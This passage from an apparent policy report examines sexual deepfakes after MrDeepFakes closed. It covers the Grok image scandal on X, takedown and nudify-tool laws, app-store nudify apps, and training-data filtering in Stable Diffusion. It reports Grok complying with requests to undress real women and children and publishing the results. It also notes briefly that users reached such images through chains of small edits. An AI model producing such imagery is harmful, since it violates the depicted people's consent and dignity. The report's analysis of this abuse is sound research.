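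The volume of posts supports the same conclusion. MrDeepFakes had about 43,000 videos in November 2023 and almost 70,000 when it closed, by DutchNews.nl's count, so it added roughly 350 a week. Website A alone gained twice that many extra posts a week, though a post there may be a single picture, which takes far less work than a video.

Better tools are the obvious alternative explanation. SWGfL, the charity that runs the UK's Revenge Porn Helpline, welcomed the closure but noted that models trained on a few social media pictures were making this abuse easier. Its helpline had seen a marked rise in synthetic cases over the previous few years. About 72% of all the posts on Website A's forum for fakes dated from the year of the study, which is consistent with that explanation.

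The synthetic control cannot remove the effect of better image generators. It corrects for anything that changes a whole site, but a better generator would increase the number of fakes without affecting how many ordinary pornographic pictures people post. The researchers would therefore measure a gap between fakes and the comparison categories even if MrDeepFakes had never closed. Civitai's removal of likeness models on May 22 may also have contributed, since a man who could no longer download a model of a particular woman might have asked someone on 4chan to make the picture for him.

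For the same reason, the study cannot rule out that fear of the law deterred some posts. If better tools would have added 1,000 posts a week to Website A, but fear of the law prevented 250 of them, the researchers would still have found an increase of 750.

### What the counts rule out

The results rule out the possibility that the vote and the closure together caused a large and lasting fall in sharing across other sites. Activity on Website A and 4chan clearly did not collapse. The two results without a significant change are less informative, because a test like this could easily have missed a modest fall in celebrity posts on Website B.

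The data stop in September 2025, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty did not begin until May 2026, so they don't show that the Act failed. People who posted fakes already risked prosecution, but sites did not yet have to remove the fakes. The duty's effect should vary between these three sites. Website B seems to honour most removal requests, Website A apparently honours none, and 4chan's posts usually disappear within days, before anyone could process a request.

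The study also covers only three sites. It leaves out nudify tools, anything people made but did not share, and Telegram, where Ajder expected many users to go.

Ajder's forecast about size looks doubtful if size means the number of people posting. More than 12,000 people had posted in Website A's forum for fakes, over six times as many as had uploaded videos to MrDeepFakes by late 2023. But he was also talking about prominence, which depends on how many people watch, and the researchers did not measure viewing. They argue that their counts are probably a lower bound on total engagement, but that doesn't follow, because posts can increase while views fall.

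Views probably fell, at least at first, though a count of new posts would not show this. MrDeepFakes was the top search result for sexual deepfakes of celebrities, and its whole archive went offline at once. Website A shows its fakes only to people who register, which is free but will put off some curious visitors. CBC found several fakes of Sarah Z., a YouTuber from Vancouver, on MrDeepFakes, and she called them "quite violating". Copies may well exist elsewhere, but strangers can no longer find them on the best-known site.

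### The comparison with sex advertising in 2018

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro see a precedent in FOSTA and SESTA, two US laws against online sex trafficking. Two weeks after Congress passed them in 2018, two large sites for sex advertising shut down. They cite Zeng, Danaher and Smith (2022), who found no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or on violence against women. Within months, the numbers of adverts and visitors had risen significantly on offshore sites beyond the reach of US law.

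The sequence of events is very similar, and Website A resembles those offshore sites, but the other two sites do not. 4chan lists a US business registration, and Website B has a Dutch registrar and presents itself as law-abiding, so a move beyond the reach of American law can't explain the increases there.

People who sold sex also needed to advertise to earn a living, which gave them a strong reason to find a new site. Much of the sharing on the three sites is unpaid, and hobbyists can lose interest when their usual site closes. This difference would probably make displacement smaller than in the 2018 case, although posting on a free forum takes so little effort that even a weak motive may be enough.

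The evidence from 2018 is better in one respect, because Zeng and colleagues had data on visitors as well as adverts and could see that the audience had moved too. Visitor data matter even more for deepfakes, because a deepfake does much of its harm by being seen. The woman it depicts may be better off if it moves to a site with fewer visitors, even if the number of posts stays the same. The risks of a meeting arranged through an advert, by contrast, are much the same whichever site carried the advert.

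## December 2025 to late 2026: Grok and the app stores

After MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025, anyone who wanted a sexual deepfake still had to find another forum, a nudify tool or a model to download. In December, Elon Musk's AI company xAI let all users generate and edit pictures with its chatbot Grok, so by the end of the year people could ask for a sexual deepfake in a public reply on X.

Requests surged on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from that date, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. Many users asked it to undress women and children or put them in sexual poses. "Immediately delete this," one woman wrote about a picture of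 herself. On January 6, X's head of product announced record engagement on the site without mentioning the images.

### How many images were sexualised

The published estimates differ mainly because researchers counted different things. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to judge whether a picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, used software to classify a random sample of 20,000 images. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH found that 12,995 were sexualised and scaled this up to about three million. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reported on another 20,000 images on January 5. Fontana and colleagues studied a later period,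 after X had restricted the tool.

| Source | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | Sexualised images of women | 41%, or 1.8 million images |
| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | Photorealistic images of anyone in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or with sexual fluids | 65%, or about 3 million images |
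| AI Forensics | Published January 5 | Images of people in "minimal attire" | 53% of the sample |
| Fontana and colleagues | February 19 to March 27 | Conversations in which a user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok complied | About 3% of image-making conversations |

Under CCDH's definition, an ordinary beach picture counted as sexualised. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that CCDH did not look at users' requests, so its total includes images of invented people as well as altered photos of real ones. The New York Times estimate has the same weakness. Neither figure is a count of synthetic intimate imagery, although the requests journalists saw leave little doubt that much of the material fits that description.

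The two narrower measures agree fairly well. Women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire in AI Forensics' sample, so roughly 43% of the images showed women dressed that way, compared with 41% in the New York Times.

The number for children is much less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of people who were probably children in its sample, and scaled this up to an estimate of 23,338. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) states that Grok generated "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse. This treats the estimate as a minimum and assumes that every picture of a child in swimwear was illegal.

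Conger and colleagues compare the number of pictures Grok made with the 43,000 videos on MrDeepFakes in 2023. Grok made pictures far faster than a community of hobbyists made videos, but the videos were pornography, while many of Grok's pictures showed people in bikinis.

### The restrictions and how well they worked

On January 8, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. Subscribers could still use Grok to undress people in images. Virginia, which sued over Grok in November, said in its lawsuit that the change "simply made that generation profitable", according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026).

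On January 14, X announced that nobody could use Grok's account to make images of real people in "revealing clothing such as bikinis". IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) described a narrower promise to stop such edits where they are illegal. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website continued to make sexual images in private.

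X was also slow to remove images Grok had already posted. On January 15, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still online, Engadget reported. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct URL could still open it.

The best evidence on the following weeks comes from Fontana and colleagues, who confirmed 1,526 cases among 50,041 conversations in which Grok had made an image. The cases continued throughout the study, and on the worst day made up slightly more than 6% of these conversations. Blocking bikinis did not address most cases, because only 5.2% involved a request for swimwear, while 60.4% involved making someone's clothes more revealing in some way.

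This 3% and CCDH's 65% measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the restrictions had nearly solved the problem. CCDH counted images of people in swimsuits, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted a conversation only if it contained an explicit request and an annotator confirmed that Grok had complied. The annotator rejected 42% of the conversations that their software had flagged. They also had no data from before the restrictions. The total number of images certainly fell in January, but nobody has shown whether the abusive share did.

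### Why central control did not prevent it

xAI generated every image on computers it controlled, so it could change the rules for all users at once. It could have blocked requests to sexualise uploaded photos, checked each picture before Grok posted it, or switched off editing until it had a working filter. The publisher of a downloadable model such as Stable Diffusion can do none of this once people have copies.

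X could also see who was making the requests, which nobody can do when a model runs on private computers. Fontana and colleagues traced the 1,526 cases to 839 users. Nine of them were responsible for a fifth of the cases, so banning a few repeat users would have achieved a good deal. X had said it would permanently suspend people who used Grok to make illegal nudes, and by then it was charging them for the tool, which should have made it harder to return under a new name.

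xAI had done little to prepare. For most of 2025, Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people, according to Vergnolle. European law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, but none of X's three reports mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

Virginia alleges in its lawsuit that the weak safeguards were a business decision. xAI marketed a "spicy mode", and its published instructions told Grok to "assume good intent" and that "girl" did not necessarily mean a child. Virginia says most major AI developers, by contrast, designed their products to prevent sexualised images. These are allegations, and the companies did not respond to the Associated Press, whose report OPB carried. The contrast also somewhat flatters competitors, since a WIRED investigation cited by Ding and colleagues found that people had used ChatGPT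 and Gemini to strip women in photos down to bikinis. However, those chatbots answer in private, while Grok published its pictures where the woman's own followers would see them.

The instructions and the marketing suggest that xAI knowingly accepted much of this risk. Even a more careful company would have found filtering difficult. Fontana and colleagues found that users often reached a sexual image through several small edits, each of which could look harmless alone. A filter has to check the original photo and the whole conversation, not just banned words or nudity.

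### Governments and regulators

Malaysia and Indonesia acted fastest, temporarily blocking Grok in January. Authorities in Britain, France, India and the United States opened investigations. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened its case against X on January 12. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) called the new restrictions "a welcome development" but kept the case open.

Ofcom's investigation into X was still open in the autumn. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on October 14, explains that the regulator had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and had not issued provisional findings. Ofcom had already found a fault that let unverified accounts see some pornography. X fixed it at once, and Ofcom says it was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and in the most serious cases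 it can ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw.

The European Commission opened a formal investigation early in 2026 and had not concluded it by December 3. Vergnolle wrote that day that European regulators were under intense pressure from the US government to enforce their rules less strictly. In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on November 23 under consumer protection law. Virginia alleges that X misled the public about its January restrictions, because people could still make synthetic intimate images through Grok's app and website. It is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation.

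Investigations of this kind take time because a regulator has to gather evidence and let the company reply. Only X could give a woman whose picture was on the site in January the help she needed within hours.

### Apple's private threat

In January, three US senators urged Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, according to Senator Wyden's office, and 28 advocacy groups made a similar appeal. Both apps stayed in the stores, and neither company replied to questions from Engadget, which noted that the stores had removed other developers' similar tools.

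In April, NBC News obtained a letter in which Apple told senators that it had privately threatened in January to remove Grok from the App Store. According to the letter, quoted in MacTech (2026), Apple decided that the X app had largely fixed its problems but that Grok's app still broke the store's rules. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reported that Apple rejected xAI's first attempted fix and accepted a second.

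Apple's threat seems to have worked where X's public promises had not, since the January 14 restrictions did not apply to Grok's app. Governments were pressing xAI at the same time, so Apple may not deserve all the credit. Because Apple kept the matter secret, other developers could not learn from the case what it would tolerate, and outsiders could not check whether the second fix was adequate. Apple also has no such power over Grok's website.

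### Nudify apps in the stores

Besides Grok, a general chatbot with a sexual use, the stores carried many lesser-known apps that could digitally undress people. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a non-profit group, found dozens of them, according to press coverage that Senator Ossoff's office (2026) cited in a letter to Apple. In April the group found that searches for "nudify" and "undress" led to such apps and that the stores ran adverts for similar ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple, Google Offer 'Nudify' Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026). The group's third investigation of such apps that year, *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), was published in October.

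San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters in July about 13 apps, eight in Apple's store and five in Google's. Most were advertised as face-swapping tools. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026) reports that Chiu gave the companies 28 days to remove the apps and cut ties with their developers. TechSpot reported that he accused the companies of "aiding and abetting" the sale of illegal deepfakes because they processed the apps' payments and kept a share. Apple and Google have the same power over these apps that a payment processor had over Civitai, but they also earn money from every sale.

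For its October investigation, the Tech Transparency Project set up two accounts in each store for a fictional 13-year-old boy and turned on parental controls for one of the two. It searched for 14 terms and tested the first 15 apps from each search on pictures of AI-generated women. Both stores now blocked "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", at least for these accounts. General terms such as "face swap" and "AI photo editor" still returned apps, and across the four accounts the group found 135 that could digitally undress a woman or put her into pornography. Parental controls made little difference because both stores base age ratings on what developers say about their own apps.

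The group also reported that the 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue, using data from the analytics firm AppMagic. These totals cover all uses of the apps, many of which are general photo or video editors. The apps average about 40 million downloads each, and most of those users presumably never made nudes with them. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, mistakes the $3.9 billion for what Apple and Google themselves earned from nudify apps. The stores keep only a commission, and most of the spending was probably on other features. Nobody has published a reliable count of how often people use these apps to make nudes.

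Google told the group that it already banned sexual content in apps and any tool for nudifying pictures of people, and that it had suspended offending apps and restricted related searches. Three days after the group asked Apple for comment, Apple added an explicit ban on apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and tightened its rule against "hidden, dormant, or undocumented features". Apple says some developers add nudify functions after its reviewers approve an app.

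That explanation is plausible for some apps, but the Tech Transparency Project found 135 by typing ordinary phrases into a search box and trying the results, which Apple and Google could do every week. In early November, Sherman notes, WIRED reported on more than 400 apps that people could use to make deepfakes, so the new wording had not quickly solved the problem. The deleted apps also still worked on the test phones, so removal did not stop people who had already installed them.

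### Whether people now agree that this is wrong

Hardly anyone in authority defended the images. Governments that otherwise had little in common condemned them, and X declared "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity while Grok was still producing it in private. Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship* reported Musk's complaint that critics wanted an "excuse for censorship", which objects to regulation without defending the images. Among governments and large companies, the norm against making fake nudes of real people without their consent looks settled.

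The norm against synthetic intimate imagery is less settled for pictures that stop short of nudity, such as a stranger in a bikini, and some users plainly reject it. These users may be a fairly small group. In Fontana and colleagues' study, the people behind the confirmed cases made up 4.2% of everyone who asked Grok for an image, though the study did not cover private use and began after X had limited the tool to subscribers.

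The companies agreed on the norm but did little to enforce it. X had banned synthetic intimate images in 2018, and both app stores prohibited nudify apps, yet each company acted mainly after journalists, campaigners or officials had embarrassed it. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed the ban on nudification tools that took effect in December 2026 or should have enforced existing law instead. The Grok case supports her doubts about new rules, because X already had a legal duty to assess and reduce the risks from such images. But that duty let X judge its own risks first, and a ban on the tool gives a company less room to decide it has nothing to report.

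## May 2025 to December 2026: Laws on removal and laws on tools

Before May 2025, no federal law required an American website to remove a sexual deepfake of an adult when the woman in it asked. Section 230, a 1996 federal provision, protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. A woman could try to sue the man who posted the fake, but she usually had no claim against the site that displayed it. Copyright was the main exception, because Section 230 does not protect sites from intellectual property claims. A site that ignored a valid copyright notice risked being sued.

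By 2024, 48 US states had laws against sharing intimate images without consent (Li, Zhang and colleagues, *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, 2024). These laws mostly punished the person who shared an image and gave the victim little help in getting it removed. They were also hard to use against someone in another state or country. So nobody outside Reddit, Pornhub and Twitter could enforce the bans those companies had announced in 2018.

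### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act makes a crime

President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on May 19, 2025. Its criminal provisions took effect immediately, but platforms had a year to set up a removal process (Congressional Research Service, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2025).

U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person online. A digital forgery is an intimate image, made or altered with any technology, that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one. If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that:

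- she did not consent to the publication;
- she had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting;
- the image is not a matter of public concern;
- the publisher intended to harm her, or the publication did harm her psychologically, financially or in her reputation.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a minor. Threatening to publish a forgery carries a maximum of 18 months, or 30 months if the forgery shows a minor.

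Someone who makes a fake and shows it to nobody does not commit this crime, and neither does someone who only watches one. The Act borrows its definition of an intimate image from an earlier law, which requires nudity, sexual fluids or explicit sexual conduct. Many of the pictures Grok generated in January 2026 showed women in bikinis and so fall outside that definition. A defendant could also argue that a prominently labelled fake is not a forgery, because nobody would take it for real. Some makers were already labelling their videos as fake in 2018.

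The crime does not directly cover publishing a likeness model, because a model is not a picture. Prosecutors could charge the publisher with aiding someone else's crime, but would normally have to show that the publisher meant to help commit it.

### Removal within 48 hours

The removal duty applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for content from users. It also applies to any site that publishes non-consensual intimate images as a regular part of its business, even if the operator selects them. Broadband providers and email services are exempt, as are most sites that mainly show material their operators select.

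The person in the image, or someone she authorises, must sign a written request. She must identify the image well enough for the platform to find it, state that she believes in good faith that it is not consensual, and give contact details. Unlike a prosecutor, she does not have to show that the image harmed her. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove "any known identical copies".

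The word "identical" limits this duty. Cropping or resizing a picture changes its file hash, and the Act does not clearly require a platform to look for altered copies. Some platforms use software that recognises similar pictures, but Li and colleagues note that edits can defeat this software too. Someone who keeps uploading slightly different versions can force the person depicted to keep reporting them.

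The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. A platform that fails to "reasonably comply" risks a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to Hindi (2026) in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*. The Act gives the woman no right to sue the platform, so she depends on the FTC to act.

### Whether the duty covers model files

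Civitai clearly provides a forum for user content, since people post pictures there as well as models. Hugging Face probably does too. The Act lists messages, videos, images, games and audio files as user content, but the list begins with "including", so other kinds of file can count.

However, the Act requires a covered platform to remove only an "intimate visual depiction", and a model file is not a picture in the ordinary sense. A woman could make Civitai delete a nude sample image of herself, but probably not the likeness model that produced it. A host could comply with the Act and still offer thousands of likeness models.

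A lawyer might try to close this gap by arguing that a likeness model meets the federal definition of a visual depiction, which includes stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image", because a computer can use the model to make pictures of a woman. The phrase fits an ordinary image file much better, since opening the file always produces the same picture. A likeness model needs a request from a user and produces a new picture, and an adapter trained on clothed photographs may contain no intimate image at all. The argument would be stronger for a model that had memorised a particular nude photograph. No court appears to have ruled on it.

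### Enforcement since May 2026

The FTC began enforcing the removal duty on May 19, 2026. It opened a website for complaints and sent warning letters to a dozen websites, urging them to comply. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), advice for people whose requests had gone unanswered for 48 hours. By early December, it had apparently not announced a complaint or penalty against any platform under the Act. Six months is a short time for a federal investigation, but until the FTC penalises a platform, companies won't know for sure how strictly it will interpret "reasonably comply".

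Prosecutors have used the criminal provisions more visibly. An Ohio man pleaded guilty in what TechSpot called the first federal AI deepfake case. In June, the Justice Department seized the domains CFake.com and SOCFake.com in what prosecutors described as the first domain seizure under the Act, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). French investigators found about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos on the site, showing 14,000 people. That is more than three times as many people as MrDeepFakes had named by late 2023. In its terms, CFake told any celebrity who objected that "practically every female celebrity in the world" was on the site too.

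A removal duty does little against a site like that, because its operators publish fakes on purpose. Seizing the domain is more effective, but it removes only the site's address, and an operator who still has the files can reopen under another name. The arrest that accompanied the seizure may matter more. Italian police had alerted the American authorities and shared evidence with France, where police arrested a 47-year-old man in Nice on June 10 and accused him of being an administrator.

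Nobody has yet measured whether the removal duty reduced the amount of imagery people share, since the counts by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro end too early.

### Copyright reports and nudity reports on X

The best evidence that a legal duty changes what platforms do comes from copyright. In 2024, Li and colleagues tested how X handled copyright and non-consensual nudity reports about the same pictures. They generated nude images of five women who do not exist, and used face recognition and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person. Ten new accounts each posted all five images, making 50 posts. The researchers then reported 25 posts as non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringement, each time writing as the woman in the picture.

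Within 25 hours, X removed all 25 posts reported for copyright, but it removed none of the others during the three-week study. It temporarily suspended the five accounts reported for copyright and took no action against the other five, although its policy called for immediate and permanent suspension.

The 50 reports were not fully independent, because X handled all the copyright reports about one woman within minutes of each other, so the study may in effect compare about five decisions with five others. Even then, if the type of report made no difference, a perfect split would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

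A more serious doubt is that the two forms differed in other ways. The nudity form asked for official identification, which an invented woman cannot have, so a real victim might have done better. But X never replied to the nudity reports, though it had asked for more information when the researchers tried a brief copyright notice before the main study. The posts also averaged only about eight views, and X may give more attention to posts that many people see.

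Even a woman who owns the rights to an image takes a risk by filing a copyright complaint. X forwards the complaint, including her name and street address, to the person who posted the image, which could tell an abuser where she lives. A removal request under the Act requires less information.

| | Copyright report to X, 2024 | Nudity report to X, 2024 | Request under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Yes | Yes | Yes |
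| Street address | Yes | No | No |
| Official identification | No | Yes | No |
| Link to the original image | Yes | No | No |
| Legal deadline | "Promptly" | None | 48 hours |

### False reports and over-removal

The audit also supports the main objection to fast takedown, that platforms will remove lawful material. The US Copyright Office does not recognise copyright in images made entirely by AI, so X probably removed 25 posts on invalid claims. Li, the audit's lead author, told Hindi that a law requiring fast removal "risks creating collateral damage".

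The Act gives platforms good reason to remove images before checking them. A platform can be penalised for leaving an image up, but is protected if it removes a lawful one in good faith. The Act sets no penalty for a false request and gives the person who posted the image no way to contest its removal. The criminal provisions exempt matters of public concern, but the removal duty does not. A politician could try to suppress a newsworthy picture, or a harasser could pose as an adult performer and report the pictures she sells.

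One reply is that wrongly removing an image does less harm than leaving a fake one up. A performer who wrongly loses a picture can usually post it again, but a platform can't retrieve a fake nude that strangers have saved. The duty also covers only intimate images, and only the person shown or her representative can make a valid request. These points justify the short deadline but not the lack of an appeal. Congress could let uploaders contest removals, and punish people who knowingly make false requests, without delaying any removal.

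Even a perfectly run removal system leaves most of the work to the victim, who, as Li pointed out, still has to search for the images, document and report them, and start again when they appear on another site. Laws on tools try to prevent people from making the images.

### State laws on tools

Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes, from 44 states, and found that only five explicitly target technology companies or developers. The vast majority punish individuals who make, request or share the images. Of the five, the California and New York laws cover reporting or removing images on websites. The Tennessee, Arkansas and Texas laws address the technology that makes the images, though Texas exempts developers of publicly accessible AI software in at least some circumstances. The count may be slightly low, because MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in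 First-of-Its-Kind Law* mentions a California law aimed at nudification operators that does not seem to be the one they counted.

Tennessee prohibits knowingly possessing, distributing or producing tools "designed for the purpose of creating" unlawful material. Arkansas allows its attorney general to sue the developer or provider of image-generation technology that lacked reasonable safeguards and that someone used to make a deepfake. Ding and colleagues point out that a nudify tool nobody had used could violate Tennessee's law but not Arkansas's.

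The two tests affect open-weight models differently. Tennessee's law could apply to someone who publishes an adapter designed to make the prohibited material, or who knowingly keeps a copy. It would not cover a base model such as Stable Diffusion, which has many other uses, and it probably would not cover a likeness model with innocent sample pictures. In Arkansas, the developer of a base model might have to defend its safeguards once people had used the model to make fakes, and a filter that any user can delete may not count as reasonable. Arkansas's law is therefore broader, but it leaves developers of open models unsure whether any safeguard would be enough.

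State officials have also tried persuasion. Forty-seven attorneys general wrote to Google, Yahoo and Microsoft in 2025, complaining that searches for nudify tools led directly to them without a warning. Another letter urged six payment companies, including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal, to find and drop sellers of the tools and images. Search engines matter more for models that people share for free, because they could stop listing the pages where the models appear.

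San Francisco sued 16 nudify websites in 2024. Such a suit can stop a website from undressing people in pictures for its visitors, but it does not bind someone who published the weights of a model the site uses.

### Minnesota's ban and xAI's challenge

In 2026 Minnesota became the first state to ban nudify tools outright. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users "access, download, or use" it to nudify a picture of an identifiable person. The law applies only if the result is realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the intimate body part belongs to the person shown. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each access, download or use. The person shown can also sue for up to three times their losses, plus punitive damages.

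The law exempts tools that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user, which should protect ordinary photo editors. This exemption makes it unclear whether the law covers someone who publishes model weights. The words "download" and "software" suggest that it could, although Ding and colleagues read the law as covering nudify apps and other interfaces but not the models behind them. A publisher could claim the exemption because running a downloaded model takes some technical ability. But the exemption refers to skill in "directing, shaping, or controlling the output", which doesn't include installing software, and a nudify model may need only a click once installed. A publisher who packaged the model as a ready-made program would have the weakest defence.

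The law also leaves Section 230 in place, which may protect a host such as Hugging Face from claims over tools its users uploaded. xAI has a weaker argument for that protection because Grok generates the images itself.

xAI sued three days before the law took effect on August 1, arguing that it violates the First Amendment. In Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, a writer who condemns nudify apps and Grok's bikini pictures nevertheless agrees with the company. Masnick compares the law with Minnesota's earlier ban on sharing private sexual images, which the state's supreme court upheld in 2020. The court applied strict scrutiny, under which a law that restricts speech must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The earlier law passed because it covered only intentional sharing without consent, where the sharer knew or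 should have known that the person expected privacy. It also had seven exemptions, including ones for medical treatment, research and matters of public interest.

The new law has no exception for consent, so an app's owner could face a penalty even if a woman used the app to make a nude picture of herself. Masnick's criticism is persuasive on this point, and legislators could fix the problem with one sentence.

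The lack of an intent requirement is harder to fix. The operator of an automated tool seldom knows about any particular picture, so a law that required proof of intent to undress a particular woman would rarely apply. Arkansas's test of reasonable safeguards would work better. xAI says its image tool has "rigorous protections" against sexualised images of real people, and a court could use that test to decide whether they were adequate.

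Two courts have disagreed about whether Minnesota can enforce the law while the case continues. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported that the district judge, Donovan Frank, allowed enforcement on September 4. He found that xAI had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm and had waited too long to seek emergency relief. He also said "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*.

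On October 2, the federal appeals court for the region put the law on hold, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), citing CBS Minnesota, describes the order as a single sentence without reasons. Neither ruling decides whether the law is constitutional. The law had been in force for only two months when the court paused it, and it apparently remained on hold in early December.

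### Britain and the European Union

Britain goes further than US federal law in punishing the people who make the images. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence, from February 2026, to create a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent or to ask someone else to make one. The offence applies even if the image is never shared, though the police are unlikely to find out about such cases. People who publish the models used to make these images are not directly covered.

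In December 2025, the British government announced that it would also ban nudify tools. A ban on supplying them could apply to someone who publishes an adapter made for nudifying. It would be much harder to apply to someone who publishes a general base model, because they could point to the model's many lawful uses.

The European Union's AI Act requires synthetic images to be marked, but this does little for a woman shown in a sexual deepfake. The EU's ban on nudification tools, which took effect in December 2026, helps her more directly. The Act exempts much open-source software from its other duties but not from its prohibitions, so giving a nudify tool away is no defence. However, the prohibitions apply to AI systems, and the Act treats a model as one component of a system. The ban therefore seems to apply more clearly to someone who publishes a complete nudify program than to someone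 who uploads only an adapter file.

The EU's Digital Services Act puts duties on the host rather than the uploader. A host can lose its protection from liability if it knows a file is illegal and leaves it up, and the largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their services create. But the Act mostly relies on other laws to define what is illegal. A woman who reports a fake nude of herself will usually have a clear case. To get a likeness model removed, she may have to show that the model itself is illegal, though its sample pictures may show her fully dressed. Data protection law may help her, because someone trained the model on her photographs.

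## What hosts of downloadable models can control

Most US state laws on intimate deepfakes punish the people who make or share them, so companies still make most of the decisions about model files. A developer chooses the training data and the licence before releasing a model. A host such as Civitai or Hugging Face decides what people can upload, who can download it and how easy it is to find. Neither can recall a downloaded copy.

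### Stable Diffusion 2 as a test of filtering

A developer can filter sexual pictures out of the training data so that the model has few examples of nudity to learn from. Stability AI released the first versions of Stable Diffusion in 2022. As Kamachee, Casper and colleagues recount in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), those versions had learned from LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web pictures that included pornography and some child sexual abuse material. They came with a filter on sexual results, but anyone who downloaded the model could switch it off. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, the company removed adult pictures from the data before training.

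Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, said the company removed NSFW images from Stable Diffusion v2 to protect children. An image model can combine concepts it learned separately, so one trained on both images of children and pornography may be able to produce abuse images unlike any in its training data. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote, as quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. Some users called the removal censorship. A moderator of Unstable Diffusion, a project to build a model without restrictions, argued that nobody restricts what an artist's brush can draw.

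The filter also affected users who had no interest in nudity. Stability AI admitted in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The company loosened the filter within weeks, though the new setting still removed adult content.

Kamachee and colleagues later searched Civitai for sexual images and models based on each generation of Stable Diffusion.

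| Version | Hits for three sexual search terms | Adapted models tagged as sexual | Sexual models per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x (from August 2022) | At least 179,345 | 37,075 | 49 |
| 2.x (from November 2022) | 128 | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL (July 2023) | At least 300,000 | 19,015 | 69 |

Version 2 failed to attract people who made sexual images, but it was unpopular with other users too. The ratios imply that users built only about 930 non-sexual models on it, compared with about 75,700 on version 1. Version 1 had about 200 times as many sexual models as version 2 and about 80 times as many non-sexual ones. The filter may have contributed to the general unpopularity by making the model worse at drawing people. Stability AI had also replaced the component that interprets users' requests, which made the model worse at imitating celebrities and well-known artists. Fortune (2022) reported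 that Mostaque was less keen to discuss whether fear of legal action had motivated that change.

Users who disliked version 2 could keep using version 1, which Stability AI could not withdraw. The filter made version 2 unattractive for making sexual images but did not obviously reduce the number of such images people made. Sexual use rose again with SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues infer that the company had resumed training on sexual material, although it did not publish those details.

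### Whether filtering survives further training

Mostaque told his critics that they could put sexual content back into the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on pictures of their choice. Recent research on image models supports him. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) trained models on data from which they had removed pictures of children. They then tested whether the models could draw a child wearing glasses, because testing for sexual images would have raised legal and ethical problems.

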